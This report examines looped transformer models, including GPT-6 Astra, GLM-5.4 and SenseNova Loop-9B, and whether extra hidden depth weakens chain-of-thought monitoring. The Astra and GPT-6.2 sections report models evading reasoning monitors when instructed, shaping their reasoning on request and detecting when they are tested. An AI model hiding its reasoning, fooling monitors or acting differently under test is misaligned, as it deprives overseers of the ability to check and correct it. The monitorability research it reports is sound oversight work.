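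Mixture-of-Recursions, from 2025, saves computation by giving some tokens fewer passes through the shared layers. A small added network, the router, sets the number of passes for each token according to how much work it seems to need. After training on 20 billion tokens, a version with up to two passes scored 0.6 points higher than an ordinary model while using about three-quarters of the estimated computation. In the same study, a model that gave every token two passes had a worse loss than the ordinary one. The savings are harder to achieve in use because tokens that finish at different times can leave parts of a chip idle, and later passes may lack keys and values for tokens that stopped early. Ouro can also select an answer from an early pass, but according to an analysis that Le and colleagues cite, its released code still runs the remaining passes.

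### Mixture-of-Loops: cheaper to serve, but not to train

*Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ByteDance and university researchers published in November 2026, proposes a way to remove most of the extra cost of serving looped models. In most looped models, the second pass over a token starts from the vector that the first pass produced, so the passes must run one after the other. In the paper's main designs for fast serving, each pass starts from the token's original vector and uses the previous pass only through the keys and values for earlier tokens. Those are already in the cache when the model generates a new token, so each new token needs only one pass.

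The recommended version, U-MoLT, repeats only the lower half of the stack. With 700 million parameters, it matched the final loss of an ordinary model, OLMo 3, after 232.8 billion tokens instead of 400 billion, which the paper reports as 1.7 times the token efficiency. But training still takes two passes, which doubled the computation in the paper's experiments with 113-million-parameter models and raised the time per training step from 494 to about 980 milliseconds. If the same ratio holds at 700 million parameters, training on 232.8 billion tokens with looping takes as much computation as training on 466 billion without it, about 16% more than the ordinary model's 400 billion. The true difference may be smaller, since the looped model was partway through a run planned for 400 billion tokens and might have done better in a run planned to end at 232.8 billion.

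Zhu and colleagues don't set out to compare U-MoLT with a larger model at equal training computation, but their results allow a rough comparison, because they also trained OLMo 3 with 1.5 billion parameters on the same amount of data:

| Model | Approximate training computation | Average of 10 tests | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 700 million | 1.0 | 56.6% | 15.64 |
| U-MoLT, 700 million | 2.0 | 59.1% | 14.86 |
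| OLMo 3, 1.5 billion | 2.1 | 61.2% | 13.86 |

At equal parameters, looping added 2.5 points. But for about the same training computation, the larger ordinary model gained 4.6.

U-MoLT does much better on serving speed. With 113 million parameters and a prompt of 4,096 tokens, it took 997 milliseconds to process the prompt and run 64 further steps. OLMo 3 took 1,001 milliseconds, and a looped OLMo 3 took 1,974. The faster method barely changed how well U-MoLT predicted text. These timings are for a tiny model answering one request at a time, so they may not hold for a large commercial service. If they do hold, a company that spends far more on serving than on training might accept the higher training cost to get a better model at the same running cost.

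However, the faster method makes U-MoLT one of the looped designs with no limit on hidden depth, because its first layer can read keys and values made from the lower half's final output for earlier tokens. With six repeated layers, the longest path that doesn't pass through text is about 6,000 layers over 1,000 tokens. There is no sign that the model uses this path for long chains of hidden reasoning. It was trained with only two passes, and it predicted text no better with the longer path than with two full passes. But a developer could adopt this design purely to reduce costs and end up with far more opaque serial depth than an ordinary looped model has.

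### Why loop counts fell

Loop counts fell from an average of 32 in Huginn to four in Ouro and two in Loopie and Nanbeige, mainly because each extra pass takes as much compute as the last but improves results less. Doubling Huginn's passes from 8 to 16 raised its HellaSwag score from 58.5% to 64.7%, but doubling them again to 32 added only half a point and cut its speed from 380 to 201 tokens per second. Chen and colleagues found that the benefit of looping approaches a limit, which is higher for models with more experts. Of the formulas they fitted to models with up to eight passes, the one with a limit best predicted the results for 16.

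Many passes are practical in a small research model, but in a large training run the same computation could go into separate layers, more parameters or more data. Gao and colleagues found that the second pass gave the most benefit relative to adding separate layers. In the *SMELT* experiments, two passes also worked better than three or four. Nanbeige's developers found that using more than two passes added little, slowed training and made it less stable.

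The trend could reverse if memory for weights becomes the main constraint. For a model of fixed size, Chen and colleagues predict that the best loop count rises with the training budget, and Parcae's developers found the same. When size can vary, the predicted best count depends on memory. For one training budget, Chen and colleagues' formula gives two passes if the weights must fit in 3 gigabytes, and a larger model with a single pass if 10 gigabytes are available. Frontier laboratories have far more memory than that, so this work gives them little reason to use many loops, although it covers only small models. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) describes a way to use more passes in mixture-of-experts models, but tests it only up to about 1.7 billion parameters.

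### Running more loops, or adding them later

Huginn is the main example of a model that can use more passes than it usually had in training. Its developers chose the number at random for each training step, with an average of 32, and then ran the finished model with as many as 64. But according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, training occasionally included 64 passes. Huginn therefore shows that a model can handle a wide range of pass counts if it was trained with them, but not that a model trained with two passes could use 20.

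Other results are mixed. The same essay includes an AI-written summary of the literature, most of which the essay's author hadn't read. According to the summary, Fu and colleagues found that performance became unpredictable beyond the trained loop count. Kohli and colleagues trained a four-layer block with eight passes on problems of up to 12 steps, and extra passes let it solve some longer problems.

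Reducing the loop count is easy but can lower a model's scores. The looped model from Meta averaged 46.9% with five passes, 43.0% with two and 36.6% with one. A laboratory could therefore sell a faster, weaker setting of the same model, but it would probably need to train the model further to gain much from additional passes.

Developers can also add loops to an existing model, but Nanbeige's developers found that training a looped model from scratch worked significantly better. Zhu and colleagues converted Qwen3.5-0.8B, an ordinary open-weight model, and trained it on another 100 billion tokens. Its average loss fell to 2.480, against 2.496 for an unconverted copy with the same extra training. The copy needed about 1.4 times as many tokens as the converted model to reach that loss of 2.496, but the second pass added computation for each token, so the conversion probably did not save computation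 overall.

A laboratory under competitive pressure could convert an existing model quickly, since 100 billion tokens is less than 0.4% of the tokens used to train Nanbeige from scratch. But these experiments suggest that conversion would bring only a small part of the gain.

### Do these models still write out their reasoning?

Ouro, Loopie and Nanbeige all write out their reasoning, though Nanbeige also has a mode that doesn't. Loopie's developers allowed it up to 32,000 tokens per response during reinforcement learning, and raised the limit to 64,000 when more than a tenth of its responses were being cut off. Nanbeige's developers trained it to keep its reasoning concise, so short reasoning wouldn't necessarily be a result of the second pass.

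Huginn's developers had the more ambitious aim of letting a model use more computation on a difficult problem by adding passes instead of words. But Huginn is a small model from early 2025, and its results don't show that extra passes can replace a long written solution.

Looping may still shorten written reasoning. Raschka points out that a model that does more work per token might need fewer written steps, as a larger ordinary model might. The closest thing to a test of this used Ouro, with responses limited to 2,048 tokens. Ouro scored 86.0% on MATH-500 when training rewarded its predictions on every pass, and 71.6% when training rewarded only the final pass. So a looped model can learn to achieve more in a short response. But the test didn't include an ordinary model using the same compute, so it doesn't show how much one would have needed to write.

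Two passes are also far too few to replace a long chain of thought. Nanbeige's second pass adds 22 layers of sequential computation before each token, while writing another 1,000 tokens adds 44,000 layers.

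## GPT-6 Astra: a frontier laboratory adopts a limited form

The experiments with small looped models give a laboratory a modest reason to run some of its models' layers twice, but little reason to run them dozens of times. OpenAI appears to have acted on that reason in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model when it came out in September 2026. The case could show whether academic work influenced a frontier laboratory and whether looping is worthwhile at the largest scale, but there is less public evidence on both points than the reaction to the news suggested.

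### From the leak to the release

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, also called looping. Its source was an anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development", according to Hashim (2026) in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* The technique had reportedly improved the model's performance, but it also let the model do more thinking without writing notes to itself. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, The Information also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible, and that the approach resembled the one in the Huginn paper.

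Safety researchers reacted within hours. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had needed the models' written reasoning to work out what happened in the attack on Hugging Face, as Kahn reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* (2026).

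OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered on X a few hours after the story appeared. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that the company cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought. He conceded that this monitoring was getting harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". TNW (2026) observed that people on both sides of the exchange had written the 2025 monitorability paper together; Pachocki was one of them.

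OpenAI released Astra on Thursday 3 September, along with a system card, its report on the model's safety tests. By then the worst fears had eased, because a model only twice as deep as GPT-4 still has to write down most of a long chain of reasoning. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because they expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further. In that case, the demonstration effect would start at a frontier laboratory and spread to other companies.

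Some of the coverage overstated both the benefit and the harm. Kahn cited studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The best compute-matched result described above, from *SMELT*, is a 7% to 18% saving in training. Kahn also wrote that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer, but Astra writes out a chain of thought, which OpenAI monitors.

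### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI has published very little about Astra's design. Pachocki did not deny that the model uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked for more detail, the company referred back to Pachocki's post. Mills (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputed The Information's story, but Mills did not specify which part. OpenAI also told Axios, which published Mills's article, that Astra does write out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional.

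Kahn comes closest to a confirmation, writing that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping, but none of the statements Kahn quotes directly mentions loops. In its account of training, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and reinforcement learning but not architecture, and it later refers only to "any architectural changes".

| Claim about Astra | Public basis |
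|---|---|
| It uses looping | One anonymous source; OpenAI has not denied it |
| Its design resembles Huginn's | The Information's report |
| OpenAI limits looping to keep reasoning readable | The Information's report, and Kahn's paraphrase of OpenAI researchers |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement |
| It makes three or four passes | A guess by an outside commentator |

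The guess in the last row comes from *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, which supposes that one pass through Astra is somewhat shallower than GPT-4 but at least half as deep. If the total depth is at most twice GPT-4's, Astra can make no more than four passes. This assumes that the whole stack repeats, but Kahn reports that OpenAI loops only part of it. If one pass were as deep as GPT-4 and a quarter of the layers repeated, five passes through that quarter would also give twice GPT-4's depth. Pachocki's figure therefore does little to narrow down the number of loops, though it limits the total depth.

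### Did academic work persuade OpenAI?

OpenAI's leadership knew about Huginn's design at least a year before Astra. As The Information pointed out, Korbak and colleagues cite the Huginn paper in their 2025 paper on monitorability, which warns about losing readable reasoning. Pachocki and two other senior figures from OpenAI, Mark Chen and Aleksander Madry, co-wrote the monitorability paper.

That is evidence that OpenAI knew about Huginn, but not that Huginn's results led it to build a looped model. Academics had been studying looped transformers since 2023, so Astra's resemblance to Huginn doesn't show where OpenAI got the idea. Huginn also gave laboratories little reason to expect a gain for the same compute. Its most distinctive result was that a model could use up to 64 passes, and nothing suggests that Astra does anything similar. If Astra uses only a few loops, it would have more in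 common with Ouro and Loopie. Loopie's paper came out only in July 2026, surely too late to influence Astra's design.

The timing can also be explained without outside work. An essay on Astra's architecture asks why the change happened in 2026 if the idea had been around for three years. One suggestion is that recurrent designs become more practical as laboratories spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning and less on initial training. In that case, OpenAI would have adopted looping because it had changed how it divided its own compute.

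Most likely, published work supplied or refined the idea, and OpenAI adopted it because of its own experiments at larger scale. That isn't a clear demonstration effect by the definition used here. OpenAI also faced no public pressure of the kind R1 created. No outside developer had a looped model that threatened OpenAI's sales, and customers weren't asking why OpenAI had not built one.

Astra is also ambiguous evidence of restraint. If The Information is right that OpenAI limited looping to keep reasoning legible, the company gave up some performance for monitorability. But the studies of smaller models found that two passes usually make better use of compute than many, so a laboratory that cared only about performance might have chosen a similar number of passes.

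### How Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra is substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. In the main tests, one model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. For example, testers add a hint to a problem, and the monitor judges whether the hint influenced the answer. Some monitors see only the written reasoning, some see only the actions and final output, and some see everything.

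The score, called g-mean², combines how often the monitor detects something when it is there with how often it reports nothing when nothing is there. The basic calculation multiplies these two rates. A monitor with rates of 90% and 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because its second rate is zero.

Monitors that read only the model's reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths. Monitors that saw everything also generally did worse with Astra, while monitors that saw only actions did better. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs and is sometimes empty. When the two models were compared at the same, longer reasoning lengths, the gap largely closed on three of the tests.

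We would expect part of this pattern from any more capable model, because a model that writes fewer steps leaves less to read even if it has no tendency to hide anything. But on two tests, Astra remained harder to monitor at equal length. One test used health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. Oddly, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion's influence more often than Sol's did, so a monitor could learn more from the answer than from the reasoning.

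OpenAI also measured CoT controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its own reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase letters. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it for a monitor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own version of this test before the release and measured how much mathematics Astra could do with no written reasoning:

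| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability, reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| No-CoT time horizon in mathematics (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

When testers told the models to evade monitoring, Astra succeeded more often than Sol, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning on tasks that require written steps.

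AISI found Astra's reasoning more compressed than that of earlier models but still generally understandable, though it contained more phrases whose meaning was unclear. Its testers had limited time and could not complete tests of Astra as an agent, so they made no claim about its overall monitorability. They also warned that contamination might have inflated the 30.9-minute figure. Contamination occurs when a model sees the test problems, or close copies, during training, so it could recall answers instead of working them out.

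### How much Astra can do without writing

The 30.9-minute figure means that Astra, without writing any reasoning, solves about half of the competition problems that would take a person that long. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a second estimate based on a much wider set of tasks. It uses 37 benchmarks from the research team's earlier study of what models can do without written reasoning. In 31 of them, the model must answer with a single token.

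The team normally estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate as tasks get longer and finding the task length at which success falls to 50%. This method failed for Astra because the model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks and there were too few long tasks to show where its success would drop off. On the single-token tasks, the curve gave an implausible horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Their final range is 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely.

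The assumption is sensible but has a large effect on the result. With different numbers and lengths of imaginary tasks, the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. An appendix gives a much lower median of two or three minutes for the 16 benchmarks that could each give a usable horizon. That is about the same as the overall estimate for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, but it leaves out the benchmarks on which Astra was nearly perfect, so it hides much of the improvement. The estimate with the imaginary tasks also falls from 19 minutes to a minute and a half if the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%.

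The raw scores avoid these problems:

| Task, with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Gains this broad make it unlikely that leaked mathematics problems explain the whole jump, although these benchmarks are also public and could be contaminated too. The team also gave Astra a different system prompt than it gave earlier models, which may have raised its scores a little.

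Many of the largest gains are on tasks with several dependent steps, where extra depth should help most, but better training would also improve results on those tasks. The small gain on Sudoku also fits poorly with an explanation based on looping, since Sudoku was the puzzle on which recurrence helped HRM and TRM most.

Extra tokens can also allow hidden reasoning. When the researchers added 500 meaningless counting tokens to each mathematics problem, Astra's score rose by about 12 points. The model can process these tokens in parallel, so they add computation without lengthening the longest chain of steps in a forward pass. Pachocki's statement about depth does not cover this kind of computation.

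### The dispute over cause

OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to more capable models and the way it trains and uses them. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published three days after the release, gives several causes and does not list architecture among them. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other models and tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line between supervised text and reasoning that it does not supervise. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better initial training lets them do more without writing out their reasoning.

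In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for the difference in controllability. It is also fairly confident that it did not directly reward or punish the content of the reasoning to any significant degree. It does not make a similar statement there about the no-CoT time horizon, the measure that looping would most obviously affect. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher at the time, went further on X and attributed the overall drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture.

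Critics reply that the drop is too large for an ordinary gain in capability. The earlier no-CoT study supports them. In that study, the same research team used data up to April 2026, and its median forecast was that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If Astra's horizon is near 30 minutes, it reached that level more than three years ahead of the forecast. Controllability also changed unexpectedly. An earlier OpenAI study found that it was higher in larger models but fell with additional post-training. In Astra it rose during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still investigating why.

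These findings suggest a cause besides steady progress, but they don't show that it was looping. Controllability was already rising before Astra. At 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instructions 1.7% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Looping can't have started that trend unless Sol also had loops, which nobody has reported.

Looping is a better candidate to explain the jump in no-CoT ability. AISI's two figures imply an increase of about 8.6 times, or just over three doublings. In the earlier study of open-weight models, each doubling went with 1.3 times as many layers. At that rate, the whole jump would take about 2.3 times Sol's depth, which is consistent with Pachocki's statement. If all of OpenAI's current models are between half and twice as deep as GPT-4, Astra could be up to four times as deep as Sol.

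This calculation only shows that depth could have mattered, since the rate is a rough estimate and may overstate the effect of loops. OpenAI hasn't published Sol's depth, and if it is close to Astra's, depth would explain very little.

In November, OpenAI published its own study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Pachocki and colleagues report that "some architectural changes" and lower perplexity in the base model, meaning better prediction of text before reinforcement learning, both improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase controllability. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

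Looping is one way to lower a model's perplexity for a given number of parameters. If OpenAI looped Astra and it predicted text better as a result, some of that gain would fall under "improved pretraining performance" in Pachocki's list. Architecture and general capability would then overlap as explanations for the decline in monitorability, since part of the capability could come from the architecture. Pachocki could be right that monitorability would have declined without any change of design, even if looping made the decline steeper, as the critics argue.

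### Why nobody outside OpenAI can isolate the effect of looping

To find out what looping did, OpenAI would need to train a second Astra without loops, using the same data and amount of computation, and compare the two. It may have done this on a smaller scale, but it hasn't published such a comparison for Astra. The public can only compare Astra with Sol, and the two differ in much besides any looping. OpenAI mentions changes to the initial training data and to the grading during reinforcement learning, and it hasn't disclosed either model's size or training budget.

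The only public claim that looping itself improved Astra's performance comes from The Information's report. OpenAI's launch announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who calls Astra "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". He may well be right, but a better score is not enough to determine which of many changes produced it.

Results from small models give a rough idea of the possible gain. According to the formula from Schwethelm and colleagues, running all of a model's layers twice makes it predict text about as well as an ordinary model with 1.38 times as many parameters. One commentator on Astra used the same multiplier in a hypothetical example, suggesting that OpenAI could train a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters and get the performance of one with 10 trillion. If the models used all their parameters for every token, two passes through 7.25 trillion parameters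 would take 45% more computation per token than one pass through 10 trillion, so OpenAI would save memory but use more computation. The *SMELT* results suggest a better tradeoff for mixtures of experts, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they hold at Astra's scale.

Outside researchers can't measure the effect on monitorability by experiment either. They would need to run Astra with one pass, then two, then three, and see how much more it could do without written reasoning. But OpenAI doesn't let them set the number of passes, and it has no plans to release the setting that switches off written reasoning. The team that estimated Astra's time horizon so had to choose the lowest reasoning effort and instruct the model to answer at once.

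### Greenblatt's three questions

After Pachocki's reply, Greenblatt welcomed the openness about depth but pointed out that it described only Astra's current configuration. The loop count might be a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. His questions, which *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes at length, come down to these:

1. Could OpenAI run Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a tiny amount of further training, and get correspondingly better performance?
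2. Is Astra a large or above-trend jump in reasoning without text, or in the ability to get past a monitor?
3. Does the architecture make it natural to increase depth enormously in a future training run?

OpenAI has not publicly answered the first question. The answer depends largely on whether it varied the number of passes during training, as Huginn's developers did, or always used the same low number. A commentator quoted in the essay thinks a fixed number of passes is perfectly sound, but that changing it from one use to the next is unreliable. Pachocki's figure is compatible with either kind of training.

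The second question has the clearest answer. Both estimates of the no-CoT time horizon suggest a large jump, well above the earlier forecast, and OpenAI's own tests also show an increase. The exact size is uncertain because of possible contamination and the shortage of long tasks. But the jump doesn't settle Greenblatt's underlying concern, since OpenAI could have produced it without any loops.

On the third question, the best public evidence still comes from outside OpenAI. Extra passes bring rapidly diminishing returns in small models, which makes hundreds of loops unattractive for now. The essay's author finds this somewhat reassuring, but warns that the trade-offs could differ at the frontier. Pachocki said in September that OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture. The November study shows that architecture can affect reasoning without text, but its main findings don't include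 Astra's loop count or a limit on future counts.

The first and third questions remain open for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November. Its depth does not appear to be public, and Pachocki's September statement covered only the models OpenAI had at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that in some tests the new model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less informative.

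On 2 December 2026, AISI wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that its pre-release testing showed a weakening of several properties that make AI systems monitorable. This fits OpenAI's view that the problem extends beyond one architecture, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI changed the loop count between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

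## GLM-5.4 and the looped open-weight models of November 2026

Eleven weeks after the news about Astra, three developers outside the frontier laboratories presented looped models within a week of each other. SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for facial recognition, released SenseNova Loop-9B on 17 November 2026. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, released Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November. The Chinese developer Z.ai announced its new flagship, GLM-5.4, on 23 November.

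GLM-5.4 is the closest real example so far of an outsider claiming a large gain from computation that nobody can read. Z.ai says the 750-billion-parameter model reaches "intelligence levels comparable to 2T ...". If looping made a model as good as one three or four times its size, every frontier laboratory would have to take looping seriously. But Maier (2026) points out in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* that Z.ai published no benchmark scores for the flagship at launch.

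| | Loop-9B | Inkling 2 Mini | GLM-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | About 9 billion | 26.4 billion | 750 billion |
| Repeated layers | 24 of 32, run twice | 12 of 24, run three times | 28 of 78, run twice |
| Layers of computation per token | 56 | 48 | 106 |
| Parameters used per token, counting repeats | 14.6 billion | 5.4 billion | About 54 billion (estimate) |
| Weights | Public | Public | Promised |

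### Converting a finished model

Z.ai acknowledges that looped models trained from scratch have tended to fall behind ordinary ones with the same training budget. It therefore started with the base model of GLM-5, which it had already trained without a loop, and added the loop during further training. The loop required extra training computation only in that stage. According to Maier, the first 26 layers of GLM-5.4 run once, layers 27 to 54 run twice, and the last 24 run once.

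In Z.ai's early attempts, the second pass simply overwrote the vectors from the first. The numbers in the vectors grew from pass to pass, and the later layers received inputs unlike any they had met in training. Z.ai's solution was a gate, a learned number g that controls how much each pass changes a token's vector. In simplified form:

new vector = old vector + g × update

The pass changes almost nothing when g is near 0 and applies its full update when g is 1. Z.ai reports that after training, the first pass makes limited changes and the second applies its full update. The first pass makes larger changes on harder tokens.

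A second change reduces the memory that looping usually needs for attention. Nanbeige keeps a full cache for each pass, but GLM-5.4 reuses the first pass's entries in the second and adds new ones only for the latest 128 tokens. This saves a lot of memory in a model that accepts up to a million tokens. GLM-5 also uses sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a selected subset of earlier tokens. The second pass reuses the first pass's selection, and Z.ai says selecting again would have made almost no difference.

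Sharing the cache this way also limits the hidden depth. The second pass reads results from the first, never the reverse, so information can return to the bottom of the stack only through a written token. U-MoLT, by contrast, lets its first layer read the results of deeper ones. The base model behind GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 has 78 layers and vectors of 6,144 numbers, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. If GLM-5.4 has the same dimensions, the approximate formula from Sheffield and colleagues gives an opaque serial depth of about 9,400 with a million-token context, up from 6,900 without the loop. Both figures are well below 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues found that every open-weight model with written reasoning fell under that level. GLM-5.4 therefore loops only modestly, and its success or failure would be little evidence about reasoning at length in vectors.

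### The experiment on a smaller model

The only controlled results in the announcement come from a 30-billion-parameter model with the same architecture as the larger base. Z.ai compared a looped and an unlooped version with the same number of parameters, both writing out their reasoning:

| Benchmark | Without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 19.2% | 30.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 47.6% | 56.3% |
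| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 40.3% | 47.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.2% | 53.5% |

The looped version improved on all five tests and wrote 2% to about 15% fewer tokens, mainly because its chain of thought was shorter. Z.ai takes this to mean that some of the reasoning moved from visible text into the extra layers. Maier finds this plausible but notes that other effects of the additional training could also explain it.

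The looped version used about 10% more training computation in total, so this was not a compute-matched comparison. It also takes more computation to run. If the same proportion of layers repeats as in GLM-5.4, it uses about 36% more per token and, because its answers are shorter, 16% to 33% more per answer. It seems unlikely that 10% more ordinary training would have produced gains this large on every test, but Z.ai could have tested this by giving the unlooped model that extra training.

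The baseline is also weak. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 19% on AIME, while DeepSeek-R1 scored almost 80% on the previous year's exam, so there was plenty of room for easy improvement. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 11-point gain is three or four problems. A frontier laboratory would want to know how much of the gain would remain in a model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning.

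The Qwen conversion by Zhu and colleagues was a cleaner test because the unconverted copy had the same extra training data. The converted model predicted text better in all 11 subject areas tested, so conversion seems to have a real but small benefit.

Z.ai's result still matters for how quickly a laboratory could respond to a rival. Earlier experiments suggested that converting a finished model brings only a small part of the benefit of looping. If the gains at 30 billion parameters hold up, a laboratory could add a loop to an existing model instead of waiting for its next full training run.

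### What is known about the flagship

The only published result for GLM-5.4 itself is a chart in Z.ai's developer documentation, which shows the model winning 51.1% of comparisons with GLM-5.3, tying 25.7% and losing 23.1%. Z.ai does not give the tasks, the number of comparisons or the method of judging. Even a well-documented comparison of the two models could not isolate the effect of the loop, because they may also differ in their later training.

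Z.ai had not released the weights when Maier wrote on 27 November, so GLM-5.4 was not yet an open-weight model. The company says in its announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes in *GLM-5.4*, that it plans to release them "after completing necessary safety hardening". Outsiders could use the model through Z.ai's chat service and coding products, but they couldn't examine its second pass or measure what the model does without that pass.

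Early users found GLM-5.4 slow. Maier cites early third-party coding tests, reported by TechRepublic, in which it took about four times as long as a competing model at the highest reasoning effort. *实测智谱GLM5.4｜雷霆大思考*, a review on the technology site 钛媒体, concluded that the model does a lot of reasoning and works slowly. Willison ran his usual informal test, asking for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, and got results about as good as GLM-5.3's.

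Z.ai says the model tends toward "marathon thinking", long stretches in which it reflects and corrects itself. The company says this improves accuracy, though it makes answers slower and more expensive for users. The flagship still writes at great length despite its loop, which is evidence against the idea that loops replace written reasoning, although the smaller model did write less with a loop. Long written reasoning is better for a monitor than short reasoning, as long as the text reflects how the model reaches its answers.

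### What the parameter comparison leaves out

Z.ai's headline claim compares total parameters, which determine how much memory a model's weights need. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.4's weights need about 750 gigabytes, and those of a model with 2 to 3 trillion parameters need 2,000 to 3,000 gigabytes. If Z.ai's claim about quality is right, GLM-5.4 saves a large amount of memory.

Computation depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token, and GLM-5.4, as a mixture of experts, uses only a small fraction of its total. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5* lists 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are used per token. Running 106 layers instead of 78 raises the per-token figure to about 54 billion, assuming the layers are similar in size.

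A larger ordinary model might need no more computation per token than GLM-5.4. From GLM-4.5 to GLM-5, Z.ai more than doubled the total number of parameters, from 355 to 744 billion, but the number used per token rose only from 32 to 40 billion. If the same pattern continued, an ordinary model with 2 trillion parameters would use about 54 billion per token, the same as GLM-5.4, and one with 3 trillion would use about 61 billion. This extrapolation from two models is crude, but it shows how a model could match one several times its size while saving little or no computation per token.

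Z.ai's approach compares more favourably on training compute. The company could reuse a base model it had trained on 28.5 trillion tokens and spend compute on the loop only at the end, whereas a larger model would have needed more compute for every token from the start.

The loop alone also seems unlikely to be worth 2 trillion parameters. The 28 repeated layers contain roughly 270 billion parameters. Under the formula from Schwethelm and colleagues, running them twice makes the whole model about as good at predicting text as an ordinary model with 850 billion parameters. Even if the second pass were as useful as 28 new layers, the equivalent would be only about 1 trillion. The formula is based on much smaller models, and looping may help reasoning more than it helps prediction. But a three- or fourfold gain in effective size would probably have to come mostly from other improvements in training,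 or from a comparison with older or weaker large models.

### Loop-9B

SenseTime released Loop-9B with its weights and code, so outsiders can test it. The model runs layers 4 to 27 of its 32 layers twice, for 56 layers of computation, according to the release text that the news portal 中华网 carried as *SenseNova Loop-9B 正式版* (2026). Three of every four layers use linear attention, which needs less computation because it does not compare each token with every earlier one.

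Inside the loop, the model keeps two parallel vectors for each token and learns how to mix them. SenseTime calls the method mHC, for manifold-constrained hyper-connections. SenseTime had some independent support for this choice. Schwethelm and colleagues found that in small models, passing two vectors between loops instead of one made repetition considerably more useful.

SenseTime reports its own scores for Loop-9B and its chosen baseline, Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary model with three times as many parameters. On NL2Repo, a programming test, Loop-9B scored 41.36 and Qwen scored 44.60. On AIDABench, which tests data analysis, Loop-9B scored 65.31 and Qwen scored 65.01.

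SenseTime's model compares better on computation than Z.ai's does. Loop-9B does about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 14.6 billion parameters, according to 东方财富网's *商汤科技发布SenseNova Loop-9B大模型* (2026). That is a little over half of what Qwen does. Loop-9B also needs little memory. A compressed version of its weights takes up 4.9 gigabytes, and it runs in about 15 gigabytes with a context of 256,000 tokens, according to TechNode's *SenseTime releases open-weight Loop-9B model that reuses layers for deeper computation* (2026).

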